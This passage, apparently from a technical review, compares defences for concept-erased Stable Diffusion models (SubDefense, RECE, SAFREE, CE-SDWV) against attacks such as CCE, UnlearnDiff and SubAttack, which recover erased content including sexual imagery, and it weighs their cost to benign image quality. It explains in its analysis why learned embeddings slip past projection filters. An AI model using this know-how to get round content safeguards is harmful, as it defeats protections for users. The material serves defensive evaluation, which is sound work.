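$$\{(I-P)v_i\}\ \subset\ \Big\{\sum_i\alpha_i(I-P)v_i:\ \alpha_i\ge 0\Big\}\ \subset\ \big\{(I-P)v:\ v\in\mathbb{R}^{768}\big\}$$

for UnlearnDiff, SubAttack and CCE respectively. Only CCE can reach every point in the 668 dimensions that remain. On the defended ESD model, the success rates rise in the same order.

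A simplified calculation shows how little the projection costs an attacker who can choose any vector. Suppose that the strength with which the concept appears in the picture is proportional to $g^\top v$, where $v$ is the attacker's embedding and $g$ is a fixed vector that depends on the network. With the defence, the strength becomes

$$g^\top(I-P)v=\big((I-P)g\big)^\top v .$$

The attacker does best by pointing $v$ along the part of $g$ that remains. If the removed directions contain a share $f$ of the squared length of $g$, a vector of the same length achieves only $\sqrt{1-f}$ of the original strength, and one $1/\sqrt{1-f}$ times as long restores it fully. The vector has to be 1.2 times as long for $f=0.31$, the average overlap between two independent searches, and 3.2 times as long for $f=0.9$. The embedding of a vocabulary word has a fixed length and direction, so it can't compensate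 in this way.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because the real network isn't linear and an embedding that is much too long may not produce a sensible picture. Still, it suggests that a defender gains little against CCE until the removed directions contain nearly everything the network responds to.

Chen and colleagues have a similar explanation. They think CCE's embedding is related to the concept in a complex way and shares components with many of the embeddings their search finds. They add that the search depends on CLIP's vocabulary, which may not capture everything an erased model retains.

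Nguyen and colleagues had a comparable experience when they erased learned tokens one at a time. They had found three tokens for the same concept and erased one of them at random with an existing fine-tuning method called CA. The other two still worked. They then calculated a token whose keys and values in the cross-attention layers were as close as possible to those of all three,

$$e=\arg\min_{e}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(\lVert W_K^i e-W_K^i x_j\rVert_2^2+\lVert W_V^i e-W_V^i x_j\rVert_2^2\right),$$

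where $x_1,x_2,x_3$ are the three tokens and $M$ is the number of layers. Erasing $e$ disabled all three, and its cosine similarity with each of them was above 0.6. But this gave no protection against CCE or UnlearnDiff. Erasing a token seems to affect others close to it, and a new search can find one further away.

### Removing more directions

If 100 directions aren't enough to stop CCE, the defender can remove more. Chen and colleagues removed up to 390, again on ESD with sexual content. The search times below assume their average of 20 minutes per direction.

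| Directions removed | Share of the 768 dimensions | CCE success rate (%) | Search time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85.11 | 0 |
| 100 | 13% | 75.67 | 33 |
| 230 | 30% | 65.78 | 77 |
| 270 | 35% | 37.44 | 90 |
| 320 | 42% | 28.11 | 107 |
| 350 | 46% | 18.11 | 117 |
| 390 | 51% | 8.89 | 130 |

The first 230 directions lower the rate by less than 20 points, and the next 40 lower it by 28. This roughly matches the calculation above, assuming the search gradually used up the directions that the network responds to. The position of the drop is uncertain because CCE uses a single embedding for all 900 pairs, so one unusually good or bad search shifts the whole figure. If searches vary as much as single SubAttack directions do (a standard deviation of 7.8 points), that variation could move the drop along the table but probably didn't produce all of it.

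With 350 directions removed, CCE succeeds as often as ordinary prompts do on ESD without SubDefense. This is also the first success rate below 20%, the threshold Nguyen and colleagues use in their own tests to count an attack as defeated. Finding that many directions takes nearly five days for one concept on one erased model, and ordinary pictures get clearly worse well before all 350 are removed.

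The loss of quality also makes the low rates harder to interpret. Deleting half of the token-embedding space may remove the concept, or it may make it difficult for any learned token to control the image. Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. One is to remove 390 random directions and run CCE again. The other is to take the model with 390 learned directions removed and use textual inversion to teach it something harmless, such as a particular teapot. If textual inversion failed there too, much of the protection would come from general damage.

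And if CCE did not optimise its vector through the projection, an attack that did might do considerably better than 8.89%.

### Other erased models and other concepts

SubDefense also works on models from other erasure methods, though the benefit varies. The next table shows SubAttack's success rate before and after removing 100 directions.

| Erased model | Sexual content | Van Gogh | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
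| ESD | 97.56 → 42.33 | 81.00 → 17.00 | 91.33 → 40.22 |
| FMN | 100.00 → 62.89 | 96.33 → 22.78 | 97.78 → 13.78 |
| UCE | 81.67 → 28.00 | 98.33 → 14.33 | 82.67 → 3.22 |
| SPM | 74.89 → 50.78 | 82.78 → 12.33 | 84.89 → 23.78 |

Averaged across the four models, SubAttack still succeeds in 17% of cases for Van Gogh, 20% for churches and 46% for sexual content. Sexual content may be harder to remove because it covers a wider range of pictures and more words can lead the model to produce it. That would fit the results on ESD, where the first direction for sexual content drew on more than twice as many tokens as those for the other two concepts.

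Where the original erasure was weak, SubDefense suppresses some of what it left behind. UCE produced Van Gogh's style in 71.44% of cases without any attack, but with SubDefense, SubAttack succeeds in only 14.33%. On SPM, ordinary prompts produced churches in 43.78% of cases before the defence, while SubAttack succeeds in 23.78% after it. ESD had suppressed churches much better, with ordinary prompts producing them in 9.33% of cases, but SubAttack still succeeds four times as often as that after the defence. A model that rarely produces a concept from ordinary prompts can therefore still be hard to defend.

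The paper gives inconsistent figures for two of SubAttack's rates before the defence. In their defence results, Chen and colleagues list 93.78% for Van Gogh on UCE and 82.67% for churches on FMN. In their attack results, which the table above follows, they list 98.33% and 97.78%. The 82.67% is identical to the rate for churches on UCE, so it may be a copying mistake. With the higher starting rates, the defence lowers SubAttack's rate by 84 points in both cases, rather than the 79.45 and 68.89 points reported. Chen and colleagues also write that the reduction is greatest for Van Gogh, but with the higher starting rate for churches, the reduction on FMN is 84 points for churches and 73.55 for Van Gogh.

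SubDefense also improved a model trained with STEREO, which searches for embeddings that bring an erased concept back and then trains the model against them. When Chen and colleagues removed 20 directions from this model's embedding space, the attack success rate fell from 21.67% to 6.67%. So the search for directions could still find useful ones after adversarial training, and these 20 accounted for most of the remaining attack success. This combination looks more promising than removing 100 directions from an ESD model, because it starts from a lower attack success rate and removes less of the embedding space.

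Chen and colleagues also tried SubDefense on its own, using a model with no erasure, but they treat this as exploratory. Such a model is probably harder to defend. When they ran the search for sexual content on the original Stable Diffusion, the most common stems were the concept's name and its direct synonyms, whereas on ESD, UCE and SPM they were mostly indirect associations. On an unerased model, the defender therefore has to use directions to block obvious words that erasure would otherwise have handled, and the U-Net still responds fully to anything that gets past the projection. Chen and colleagues describe SubDefense as a refinement to apply after erasure, "not complete erasure or a replacement for robust unlearning".

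### Comparison with RECE

RECE extends UCE by calculating new embeddings that still evoke the concept and erasing those too. It therefore starts from the same base model as UCE with SubDefense, so the two can be compared directly. SubDefense removes 20 directions here, and the figures are again success rates in percent.

| Concept | Attack | UCE | UCE with SubDefense | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
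| Sexual content | UnlearnDiff | 78.22 | 73.55 | 76.44 |
| Van Gogh | UnlearnDiff | 100.00 | 52.78 | 61.67 |
| Church | UnlearnDiff | 61.67 | 39.78 | 50.78 |
| Sexual content | SubAttack | 81.67 | 34.11 | 62.44 |
| Van Gogh | SubAttack | 98.33 | 29.44 | 84.44 |
| Church | SubAttack | 82.67 | 5.22 | 80.33 |

SubDefense has the lower attack success rate in every row, but the gap is much larger against SubAttack than against UnlearnDiff. Against SubAttack, it is 28 points for sexual content, 55 for Van Gogh and 75 for churches. Against UnlearnDiff, it is about 3, 9 and 11 points. The 3-point gap amounts to 26 images in 900, and if the two sets of images were independent, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about four points. For sexual content, then, neither method is clearly better against UnlearnDiff, and neither offers much protection, since the attack still succeeds in about three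 quarters of cases.

Chen and colleagues report a 64.34-point reduction for churches under UnlearnDiff, which is impossible from a starting rate of 61.67%. They give the rate after the defence as 39.78%, a difference of 21.89 points. There is a smaller error in UnlearnDiff's result for FMN on the I2P prompts, where the stated reduction is 52.58 points but the rates differ by 52.48. In both cases, the rates are safer to use than the stated reductions.

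On UCE, SubDefense's returns against SubAttack diminish quickly as more directions are added. Going from 20 directions to 100 lowers SubAttack's success rate from 34.11% to 28.00% for sexual content, from 29.44% to 14.33% for Van Gogh and from 5.22% to 3.22% for churches. For churches, the search would take about 27 more hours to lower the success rate by two percentage points.

Chen and colleagues chose RECE as the baseline because it was designed to defend UCE against attacks like UnlearnDiff. They write that they knew of no baselines for CCE, which is hard to reconcile with other work. Nguyen and colleagues had run CCE against several hardened models in 2025, and STEREO, which Chen and colleagues use as a base model, trains against learned embeddings of this kind. A comparison under CCE would be more informative than a larger lead under SubAttack.

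### Testing a defence with the search that built it

SubDefense does best against SubAttack in the comparison with RECE, and SubAttack is also the search that supplied its directions. The connection is closer than it may seem. After $r$ rounds of deflation, the vectors that the defender's search would mix next are exactly those in the defended model's table. When SubAttack looks for five embeddings on a model with 100 directions removed, it is therefore doing almost the same thing as the defender would have done in rounds 101 to 105. (The match isn't perfect, because the other words in the prompt also have cleaned vectors in the defended model.)

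The test measures how well the defender's own search still works after the defender stops. On ESD, five more directions bring back sexual content in 42.33% of cases, so many effective directions remained to be found. For churches on UCE, the figure is 3.22%, so continuing would add little. Instead of fixing the rank at 100, a defender could use this test to set it for each model and concept, adding directions until the next five rarely work. Chen and colleagues list automatic selection of directions among the improvements they want.

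A low SubAttack rate, though, is evidence of security against only one kind of search. If that search can't express some part of the concept, the defence doesn't block that part and the test doesn't detect it. The search is restricted to positive mixtures of 5,000 related tokens, but an attacker has no reason to keep to them. On ESD, CCE's attack success rate was 75.67% and SubAttack's was 42.33%, even though SubAttack had five tries for each image and CCE had one. The difference gives an idea of how much a test that uses the defender's own search can miss.

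Similar doubts arise about other defences. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences that use diffusion models, examines four such defences for text classifiers and multimodal language models. It notes that nobody had published a diffusion-based attack adapted to any of them, and calls them "unaudited in the sense that matters most". The survey calls for testing against an attacker who knows how the defence works and optimises through it.

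By that standard, SubDefense has been only partly tested. Chen and colleagues attacked the defended models again, and both UnlearnDiff and SubAttack had to work with the edited vocabulary. UnlearnDiff was not used to choose the directions, so its lower success rates are independent evidence that the defence removes something real. The results against CCE, the hardest of the three attacks for the defended ESD model to resist, cover only sexual content on ESD. The much better figures for Van Gogh and churches come from SubAttack and, on UCE, UnlearnDiff, so they don't show how often a free vector would still recover either concept.

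## What SubDefense costs in benign images

Editing the token table changes every prompt, even those unrelated to the erased concept. To measure the damage, Chen and colleagues generated images for 10,000 COCO captions on ESD with sexual content erased, varying the number of directions removed. The last column below adds CCE's success rate at the same rank, or at a nearby one if they didn't test that rank.

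| Directions removed | CLIP score | FID | CCE success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.13 | 18.23 | 85.11 |
| 20 | 30.02 | 19.02 | – |
| 50 | 29.86 | 19.09 | – |
| 100 | 29.58 | 19.20 | 75.67 |
| 200 | 28.54 | 20.92 | 65.78 (at 230) |
| 300 | 26.15 | 26.42 | 28.11 (at 320) |
| 350 | 24.72 | 30.33 | 18.11 |

At the default rank of 100, SubDefense worsens the CLIP score of ordinary images by about half a point and their FID by about one point, but CCE still succeeds three times out of four. At rank 350, CCE succeeds less than a fifth of the time, but the CLIP score falls by 5.41 points. This drop is larger than it looks on a 100-point scale, because even an unrelated image and caption usually score well above zero. Lee and colleagues criticised Diff-QuickFix, an encoder edit, for weakening the match between captions and images, and in their test it lowered the CLIP score by 3.7 points.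 SubDefense exceeds that drop by rank 300.

Chen and colleagues give no CLIP score or FID for rank 390, where CCE's success rate is lowest (8.89%). If both measures kept worsening at the same rate as between ranks 300 and 350, the CLIP score would be about 23.6 and the FID about 33.5. The true values are probably worse, since the damage per direction was growing.

Up to rank 100, each removed direction lowers the CLIP score by a nearly constant 0.0055 points or so. The loss per direction nearly doubles between ranks 100 and 200, and more than doubles again between 200 and 300, to 0.024. FID rises mostly at the start, by 0.79 over the first 20 directions and only 0.18 over the next 80. Chen and colleagues describe the change up to rank 100 as gradual, which fits both measures.

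The defence also begins to work against CCE in the steep part of the curve, which makes it more likely that general damage to the model accounts for some of the protection. If the model draws "two giraffes at a zoo" poorly, it may handle the attacker's token poorly for the same reason.

### Why ordinary words suffer

SubDefense shortens a word's vector and also turns it. Let $f$ be the share of the squared length that the projection removes from a vector $v$, and let $v'$ be what remains. The removed part is at right angles to $v'$, so $v^\top v'=\lVert v'\rVert_2^2$, and the angle $\theta$ between the old vector and the new one satisfies

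$$\cos\theta=\frac{v^\top v'}{\lVert v\rVert_2\,\lVert v'\rVert_2}=\frac{\lVert v'\rVert_2}{\lVert v\rVert_2}=\sqrt{1-f}.$$

For a random vector, $f$ averages $r/d$, so the vector turns by about 9 degrees at rank 20 ($r/d$ = 2.6%), 21 degrees at rank 100 (13%) and 45 degrees at rank 390 (51%).

CLIP's transformer was trained on the original vectors, and SubDefense doesn't retrain it, so every prompt on a defended model gives it vectors unlike those in its training. The COCO results suggest that the encoder and the U-Net work well when the vectors' directions change slightly but badly when they change a lot.

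The projection can also erase the difference between two words. In the earlier three-dimensional example, where the defence removes the first two coordinates, $(5,0,2)$ and $(1,7,2)$ both become $(0,0,2)$, so no later layer can recover which word the user typed. Real words rarely differ only inside the removed span, but a larger span contains more of what distinguishes them.

Real words can lose much more than the average $r/d$. A single direction $u$ removes from a word $w$ the share

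$$\frac{(u^\top w)^2}{\lVert u\rVert_2^2\,\lVert w\rVert_2^2}=\cos^2\angle(u,w).$$

Removing one direction takes away, on average, 1/768 (0.13%) of a random vector's squared length. If a word's cosine similarity with the direction is 0.3, it loses 9%, as much as a random vector would lose if 69 directions were removed. Neighbours such as "chapel" lose the most, but unrelated words may also lose more than the average. If all word vectors share a component, it builds up in a direction made by summing hundreds of them with positive weights, and removing that direction affects the whole vocabulary.

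A defender can calculate the share each word loses by comparing the old and new tables, without generating any images. That would show which neighbours are most at risk, but not how much their images change.

It is less clear why the damage speeds up after rank 100. The changes may build up until the network can no longer compensate for them, which is more likely than the damage speeding up because later directions draw on more words. Later directions do draw on more words than the first one, but the number of tokens that make up 90% of a direction's squared weight barely changes from the 100th direction (2,062) to the 200th (2,115), while the CLIP loss per direction nearly doubles.

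Chen and colleagues defend one concept per model, as most erasure research does. Anyone who wants to block three concepts at rank 100 each would remove up to 300 directions from the same embedding table, or fewer if the concepts share some. On ESD, removing 300 directions for a single concept lowered the CLIP score by four points.

### Compared with RECE

At rank 20, SubDefense also degrades benign images only slightly on UCE. The next table compares SubDefense with RECE. Chen and colleagues used the same 10,000 captions for all three models.

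| Concept | CLIP: UCE | CLIP: with SubDefense | CLIP: RECE | FID: UCE | FID: with SubDefense | FID: RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30.86 | 30.70 | 30.07 | 17.14 | 17.51 | 17.57 |
| Van Gogh | 31.14 | 30.94 | 30.08 | 16.64 | 16.64 | 17.11 |
| Church | 30.95 | 30.86 | 30.07 | 17.84 | 17.41 | 17.41 |

SubDefense lowers the CLIP score by 0.09 to 0.20 points, while RECE lowers it by 0.79 to 1.06. The FID results don't separate the two methods well. Chen and colleagues write that SubDefense has the lower FID for all three concepts, but the two are tied for churches, and the gap for sexual content is only 0.06. Both defences improve on UCE's FID for churches by 0.43, which is a reason not to read much into differences of that size.

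The CLIP advantage may depend on the test. A 2026 comparison of erasure methods by Saha and colleagues found a much smaller drop for RECE. It scored 0.27 points below UCE for sexual content and 0.25 below for "garbage truck", but 0.13 above for Van Gogh. They used 5,000 captions and a different test setup, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a full-point loss for Van Gogh in one test is hard to reconcile with a slight gain in the other. I have more confidence in the finding that rank 20 does little harm to UCE's benign images than in the claim that RECE does a lot.

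Both comparisons start from a model that erasure has already degraded. In Saha and colleagues' test, erasing sexual content with ESD lowered the CLIP score by 0.44 points from that of the original Stable Diffusion. In Chen and colleagues' test, SubDefense at rank 100 lowered the score by a further 0.55, so the defence reduces it by roughly as much as the erasure did.

### Words and painters close to Van Gogh

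Many of the directions for Van Gogh on UCE draw on "blue" and "star", so Chen and colleagues checked whether the defended model could still generate blue things and stars. They show three prompts for each word, with one picture before the defence and one after. The blue things and stars are still there after the defence, so blocking Van Gogh doesn't block every word that its directions draw on. But six selected examples without a score can't reveal a moderate loss, and "blue" is an easier case than "Impressionist" or "sunflowers" would be, because it appears in so many captions that have nothing to do with painting.

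A second test measures the effect on other painters' styles. Chen and colleagues generated 540 images for each version of the model, with 20 and 50 directions removed, and used CLIP to measure how well the images matched their prompts. The groups include paintings in the styles of Cézanne, Monet, Picasso, Rembrandt and Van Gogh, and paintings in no particular style. A selective defence would lower the other painters' scores less than Van Gogh's. If Monet's score fell as much, the defence would be removing a kind of painting rather than one painter's style. Chen and colleagues conclude that removing more directions (a higher rank) lowers the quality of images in related styles as well as general image quality.

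With 60 images per group, the test can detect only large losses. Suppose that the scores of single images have a standard deviation of three points. The difference between two group means then has a standard error of

$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{60}}\approx0.55,$$

so chance alone could produce a change of about one point either way. Using the same random seeds before and after would narrow that range. On COCO, removing 50 directions cost the average caption only 0.27 points, which means that a neighbour could lose three times the average without the test showing it. Relearning the defence adds further variation: in Chen and colleagues' repeated runs on sexual content, the CLIP score on 60 images varied by about 0.30 either way.

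The choice of painters and measure also makes the test fairly lenient. The paper mentions seven painters but reports results for only four, two of whom, Rembrandt and Picasso, are not especially close to Van Gogh. CLIP scores also depend on the subject of a picture, so a landscape that no longer looks like a Cézanne can still match "a landscape by Cézanne" reasonably well. The test stops at rank 50, while most of the attack results for Van Gogh come from rank 100.

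### What COCO averages hide

Researchers studying side effects have moved away from relying on averages alone. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) calls image quality on generic prompts a coarse measure and notes that newer evaluations increasingly report effects on a concept's near neighbours.

One of these is EraseBench, which Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built from over 100 concepts. For each erased concept, it lists others that look similar, belong to the same category or usually appear with it. For Van Gogh, it lists Cézanne and Émile Bernard. The researchers generated ten images for each of more than ten prompts per concept and used CLIP to classify what the images showed.

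The next table shows their results for painters, averaged over 15 erased artists, alongside the COCO scores that Saha and colleagues measured after erasing Van Gogh.

| Model | CLIP score on COCO | Erased painter recognised (%) | Similar painters recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.36 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 31.22 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| ESD | 31.22 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 31.00 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

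UCE and ESD have the same CLIP score on COCO, but UCE loses 8 points on similar painters and ESD nearly 29. AdvUnlearn loses 0.36 points on COCO and more than 40 on similar painters. FID doesn't reflect the losses on similar painters either, since it stays between 14.2 and 14.6 for all four models. The comparison combines two studies with different prompts, but the gap is far too large for the difference in prompts to explain.

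In EraseBench, erasure mainly damages concepts close to the target. After "cat" was erased, every method still produced recognisable houses and hot-air balloons 100% of the time. But the rate for panthers fell from 84% to 42% with ESD, and the rate for tigers fell from 100% to 27% with Receler, another method that trains against adversarial prompts. For most erased concepts, the typical COCO caption is about as distant from the target as a house is from a cat.

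Classification accuracy also misses some of the harm. Amara and colleagues asked 11 people to compare 50 pairs of images of unerased concepts, with one image in each pair from the original model and one from UCE, the gentlest method in the table above. The participants preferred the original model's images for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them.

Erasure did broader damage on a second benchmark. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) combined 79 everyday objects from COCO with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", and generated four images for each. The original model drew the requested object about 92% of the time. After erasure with one of six methods, accuracy on the concepts that should have survived fell to between 53% and 67%, with the largest losses on concepts similar to the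 erased one. For example, models with "blue couch" erased could no longer draw a blue chair.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If a third of ordinary objects went missing, the CLIP score on COCO would surely fall by more than a few tenths of a point, and unrelated concepts remained intact in EraseBench. The unusual combinations in the prompts may partly explain the discrepancy. The paper also contradicts itself about its scope. Its limitations section says that it leaves out fine-tuning methods, but its results include ESD and AdvUnlearn. The pattern of greater harm near the target, which appears in both benchmarks, is more reliable than the size of the average loss.

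The same study found that erasing an object can move its attributes to another object, a side effect that neither FID nor a list of neighbours would detect. For example, a model with "couch" erased may draw a blue plant when asked for "a blue couch and a potted plant". According to CLIP, attributes were on the wrong object in 35% of the original model's images and in 52% to 61% of images generated after erasure.

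Neither benchmark includes SubDefense, but a model defended with it keeps whatever damage its original erasure caused. ESD had already lost much of its ability to imitate similar painters before SubDefense removed any directions from its token table. SubDefense could also make misplaced attributes more common, because it removes a large part of the vector for "church" but much less of the vector for "blue", so the colour has only a weakened noun to attach to. Running EraseBench on ESD at ranks 0, 20 and 100 would show how much harm the defence adds, and whether losses are large for chapels and cathedrals even though they are small on COCO.

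## Filtering the encoded prompt with SAFREE and its successors

SubDefense changes the vector of every word in the vocabulary, so defending against churches also somewhat lowers the quality of images generated from a prompt about giraffes. A filter that checks each prompt as it arrives can in principle leave unrelated prompts unchanged. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, October 2024) proposed such a filter. It works on the text embedding, after the transformer has processed the prompt, and needs no training or changes to the model's weights.

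Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on models without erasure, but a developer could attach it to an erased model in the same way. SAFREE has the advantage of filtering the prompt after the transformer encodes it, so it also processes any new token an attacker adds, whereas SubDefense needs a separate step for each uploaded token.

### How SAFREE flags a token

The user lists words or phrases for the unwanted concept. For Van Gogh, these might be his name and the titles of his best-known paintings. The encoder turns each phrase into one vector, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix $C$. The matrix $P_C$ projects onto their span.

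To find out which tokens bring a prompt close to this span, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time and averages the others into a single vector $\bar p_{\setminus i}$. It then measures how much of that average lies outside the span:

$$d_i=\lVert (I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\rVert_2.$$

If the distance grows when "church" is missing, then "church" was pulling the prompt towards the span. With $N$ tokens in the prompt, SAFREE flags token $i$ when

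$$d_i>(1+\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}d_j,$$

and Yoon and colleagues set $\alpha=0.01$ throughout.

Removing one token changes the average only slightly, so even a 1% margin requires a much larger difference between tokens. Take a prompt of ten tokens in which nine have the same component $r$ outside the span and "church" has only $\beta r$. The distance to the span is $\lVert r\rVert$ without "church" and $\frac{8+\beta}{9}\lVert r\rVert$ without one of the others. The ratio $9/(8+\beta)$ exceeds 1.01 when $\beta$ is below about 0.91, so SAFREE flags "church" if its component outside the span is more than about 9% shorter than that of the other tokens.

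### What happens to a flagged token

SAFREE leaves unflagged tokens as they are and replaces each flagged one with

$$p_i'=P_{\mathcal I}\,(I-P_C)\,p_i,$$

where $P_{\mathcal I}$ projects onto the span of the prompt's own leave-one-out averages. The right-hand factor removes the listed concept. $P_{\mathcal I}$ then moves the result back among vectors of the kind that the image network normally receives from this prompt. Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing flagged tokens with the embedding of an empty prompt, which made ordinary images slightly worse (an FID of 37.6 instead of 36.5).

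The second projection can bring back part of what the first removed. Suppose the unwanted direction is the first axis of a plane and the prompt's vectors all lie on the diagonal. A flagged token at $(2,2)$ becomes $(0,2)$ after the first projection and $(1,1)$ after the second, so it keeps half of its unwanted component. SAFREE therefore doesn't guarantee that a cleaned token is exactly perpendicular to the removed directions, as SubDefense does.

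SAFREE also limits how long the filtered embedding stays in use. With $p$ for the original text embedding and $p_{\text{proj}}$ for its fully projected version, it calculates

$$t'=\gamma\cdot\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(1-\cos(p,p_{\text{proj}})\big),\qquad \gamma=10,$$

uses the filtered embedding up to step $\operatorname{round}(t')$ and returns to the original prompt afterwards. The idea is to filter for longer when the projection has changed the prompt a lot. As written, though, the formula leaves little room for that. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so $t'$ lies between 5 and 8.8, and every prompt has its cut-off between steps 5 and 9. In the ablation, adding this rule to the projection improved FID from 36.5 to 36.1 but raised the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts, P4D, from 41.7% to 46.1%.

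The last component acts on the image features inside the network. It applies a Fourier transform to the features produced with the original prompt and with the filtered one, then compares their low frequencies, which carry an image's overall structure, colour and style. According to the paper's formula, SAFREE scales down the filtered prompt's values where they are larger than the original's, but the paper's text says it scales them down where they are smaller. With all components, the attack success rate on P4D is 38.4%.

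### SAFREE's results

For sexual content, Yoon and colleagues used I2P and four sets of adversarial prompts. All the models in the table are versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4. MACE is an erasure method that fine-tunes the model with small adapters. All figures except the CLIP score are success rates in percent.

| Model | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
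| Original | 17.8 | 98.7 | 83.1 | 95.7 | 69.7 | 31.3 |
| With SAFREE | 3.4 | 38.4 | 11.4 | 58.5 | 28.2 | 31.1 |
| UCE | 10.3 | 66.7 | 33.1 | 86.7 | 43.0 | 31.3 |
| RECE | 6.4 | 38.1 | 13.4 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 30.9 |
| MACE | 2.3 | 14.6 | 7.6 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 29.4 |

SAFREE does better than UCE on all five prompt sets and better than RECE on all but P4D, where the two are nearly equal. MACE resists all five sets better than SAFREE, but its CLIP score is 1.9 points below the original model's, while SAFREE's is 0.2 below. More than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still get through SAFREE.

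The loss of 0.2 points is about the same as SubDefense's loss on ESD with 20 to 50 directions removed, so conditional filtering also degrades results on harmless prompts. One reason may be that the flagging rule compares a prompt's tokens with each other, and a harmless prompt can also contain a token that stands out. SAFREE is also slower, taking 9.85 seconds per image compared with 6.78 for a model erased with ESD.

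To test how well SAFREE removes Van Gogh's style, Yoon and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the artist of each picture from five candidates, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh 95% of the time with the original model, 80% with RECE and 35% with SAFREE. It recognised the other painters 95% of the time with the original model, 93% with RECE and 85% with SAFREE. SAFREE therefore removes more of Van Gogh's style than RECE does, but it also removes more of the other painters' styles, as the stronger defences in the previous section did with related concepts.

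SAFREE also works with newer image models. On P4D, it cut the attack success rate from 70.9% to 28.5% for SDXL and from 71.5% to 27.1% for Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net as its denoising network. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that prompts that only hint at the unwanted content can still get past it.

### An embedding outside the listed words

Suppose an attacker learns a new token for "church" and the transformer maps it to a vector with almost no component in the span of the listed words. In the ten-token example, $\beta$ and the ratio are then both close to 1, so SAFREE doesn't flag the token and it reaches the image network unchanged. If SAFREE does flag it, the projection removes only the small component inside the span.

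SAFREE therefore stops such a token only if the list covers most of the directions that evoke the concept and the flagging rule flags the token. A defence that filters every token depends only on the list's coverage. It removes any component inside the span, however small, even from tokens that look harmless, but it also changes every prompt.

Saha and colleagues criticise fixed concept lists more generally. People or language models usually write these lists, or the terms are chosen by CLIP similarity, without checking how each term steers the denoising network. Two phrases may be far apart in the text encoder's embedding space and still lead to the same picture. Deriving the subspace from images would avoid the need to name the right terms, but it wouldn't guarantee full coverage either.

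Yoon and colleagues do not report testing SAFREE against CCE or any other learned embedding. The papers on the three later filters below do not report such a test either, although one describes CCE among the known attacks. The best available comparison is SubDefense, which uses 100 directions found by searching the erased model itself. CCE still succeeded against it in three quarters of cases. A subspace built from a few dozen phrases would probably do no better, but the comparison is indirect because the two methods work in different spaces.

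### CE-SDWV: a larger vocabulary and no flags

*CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) builds the subspace from thousands of encoded tokens instead of a short list. GPT-4 writes words related to the concept, adds synonyms and puts them into sentences. The method runs each sentence through the text encoder and collects the output vectors of the relevant words and of the end-of-text tokens, which carry information about the whole sentence. For sexual content, this gives a matrix $R$ with 4,769 rows.

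Many of those vectors also contain information about the rest of their sentence. A singular value decomposition, $R=U\Sigma V^\top$, sorts the directions in $R$ by how much the rows vary along them. Tu and colleagues keep only the strongest $k$, with $k=5$ for sexual content and $k=10$ for objects. These directions should capture what the 4,769 vectors have in common and leave out details of single sentences.

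CE-SDWV then removes this subspace from every token of every prompt. For each token, it adds the vector to the matrix as an extra row, repeats the decomposition, sets the strongest $k$ components to zero and reads the token back. One extra row among thousands hardly changes the main directions (by 0.0056 degrees on average), so the result is nearly the same as an orthogonal projection,

$$c_i'\approx(I-BB^\top)\,c_i,$$

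with the $k$ directions as the columns of $B$.

Some filters treat every token because the transformer spreads a word's meaning across the prompt. Tu and colleagues removed an explicit word from an encoded prompt and found that the model could still generate sexual content from the information left in the other tokens. A filter that cleans only the most suspicious token can leave this information in place.

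Filtered tokens fit the image network less well, and details suffer. CE-SDWV therefore adjusts them during the last 20 of 50 denoising steps, so that the network's prediction comes closer to the one for the original prompt. On its own, this would bring the concept back. The method prevents it by removing the concept directions from each gradient $g$ before it updates the tokens:

$$g^{\perp}=g-BB^\top g.$$

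Tu and colleagues tested this design by counting exposed body parts in images for the 4,703 I2P prompts and measuring FID on ordinary captions. The original model had a count of 743 and an FID of 14.04. Filtering alone reduced the count to 78 but worsened the FID to 16.89. Unrestricted adjustment improved the FID to 13.72 but raised the count to 134. The restricted gradient gave an FID of 13.66 and a count of 84, so it repaired nearly all the visible damage from filtering while weakening the defence only slightly.

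The number of directions has a sharp effect:

| Directions removed | Body parts detected | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 743 | 31.34 | 14.04 |
| 1 | 314 | 30.88 | 13.52 |
| 3 | 243 | 30.87 | 13.56 |
| 5 | 84 | 30.80 | 13.66 |
| 7 | 78 | 30.51 | 13.78 |
| 9 | 62 | 30.43 | 14.21 |

With five directions, which are under 1% of the 768 dimensions, the CLIP score falls by 0.54 points, almost exactly as much as with SubDefense at rank 100. Most of the loss comes with the first direction, which suggests that the strongest direction in $R$ partly overlaps with what ordinary prompts use.

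CE-SDWV let through 8.47% of 142 I2P prompts under the UnlearnDiff attack, while SubDefense with ESD let through 41.13% on a similar set. Constraining a few directions in the text embedding may therefore protect better against attacks that use existing words than constraining a hundred in the token table. But Tu and colleagues don't specify whether the attack optimised its tokens through the filter or only against the unprotected model. If it was only against the unprotected model, the defence would look stronger than it is. They discuss CCE as related work but don't include it in their tests.

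CE-SDWV also largely preserves neighbouring concepts. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of objects and painting styles, it removed the target object in 90.90% of cases, and a classifier still recognised 99.02% of the other objects. UCE removed the target slightly more often (94.31%) but left only 39.35% of the other objects recognisable. The test prompts all follow one template, "an image of {object} in {artistic style} style", which Tu and colleagues also used to build the concept matrix, so results may be worse for prompts in other forms.

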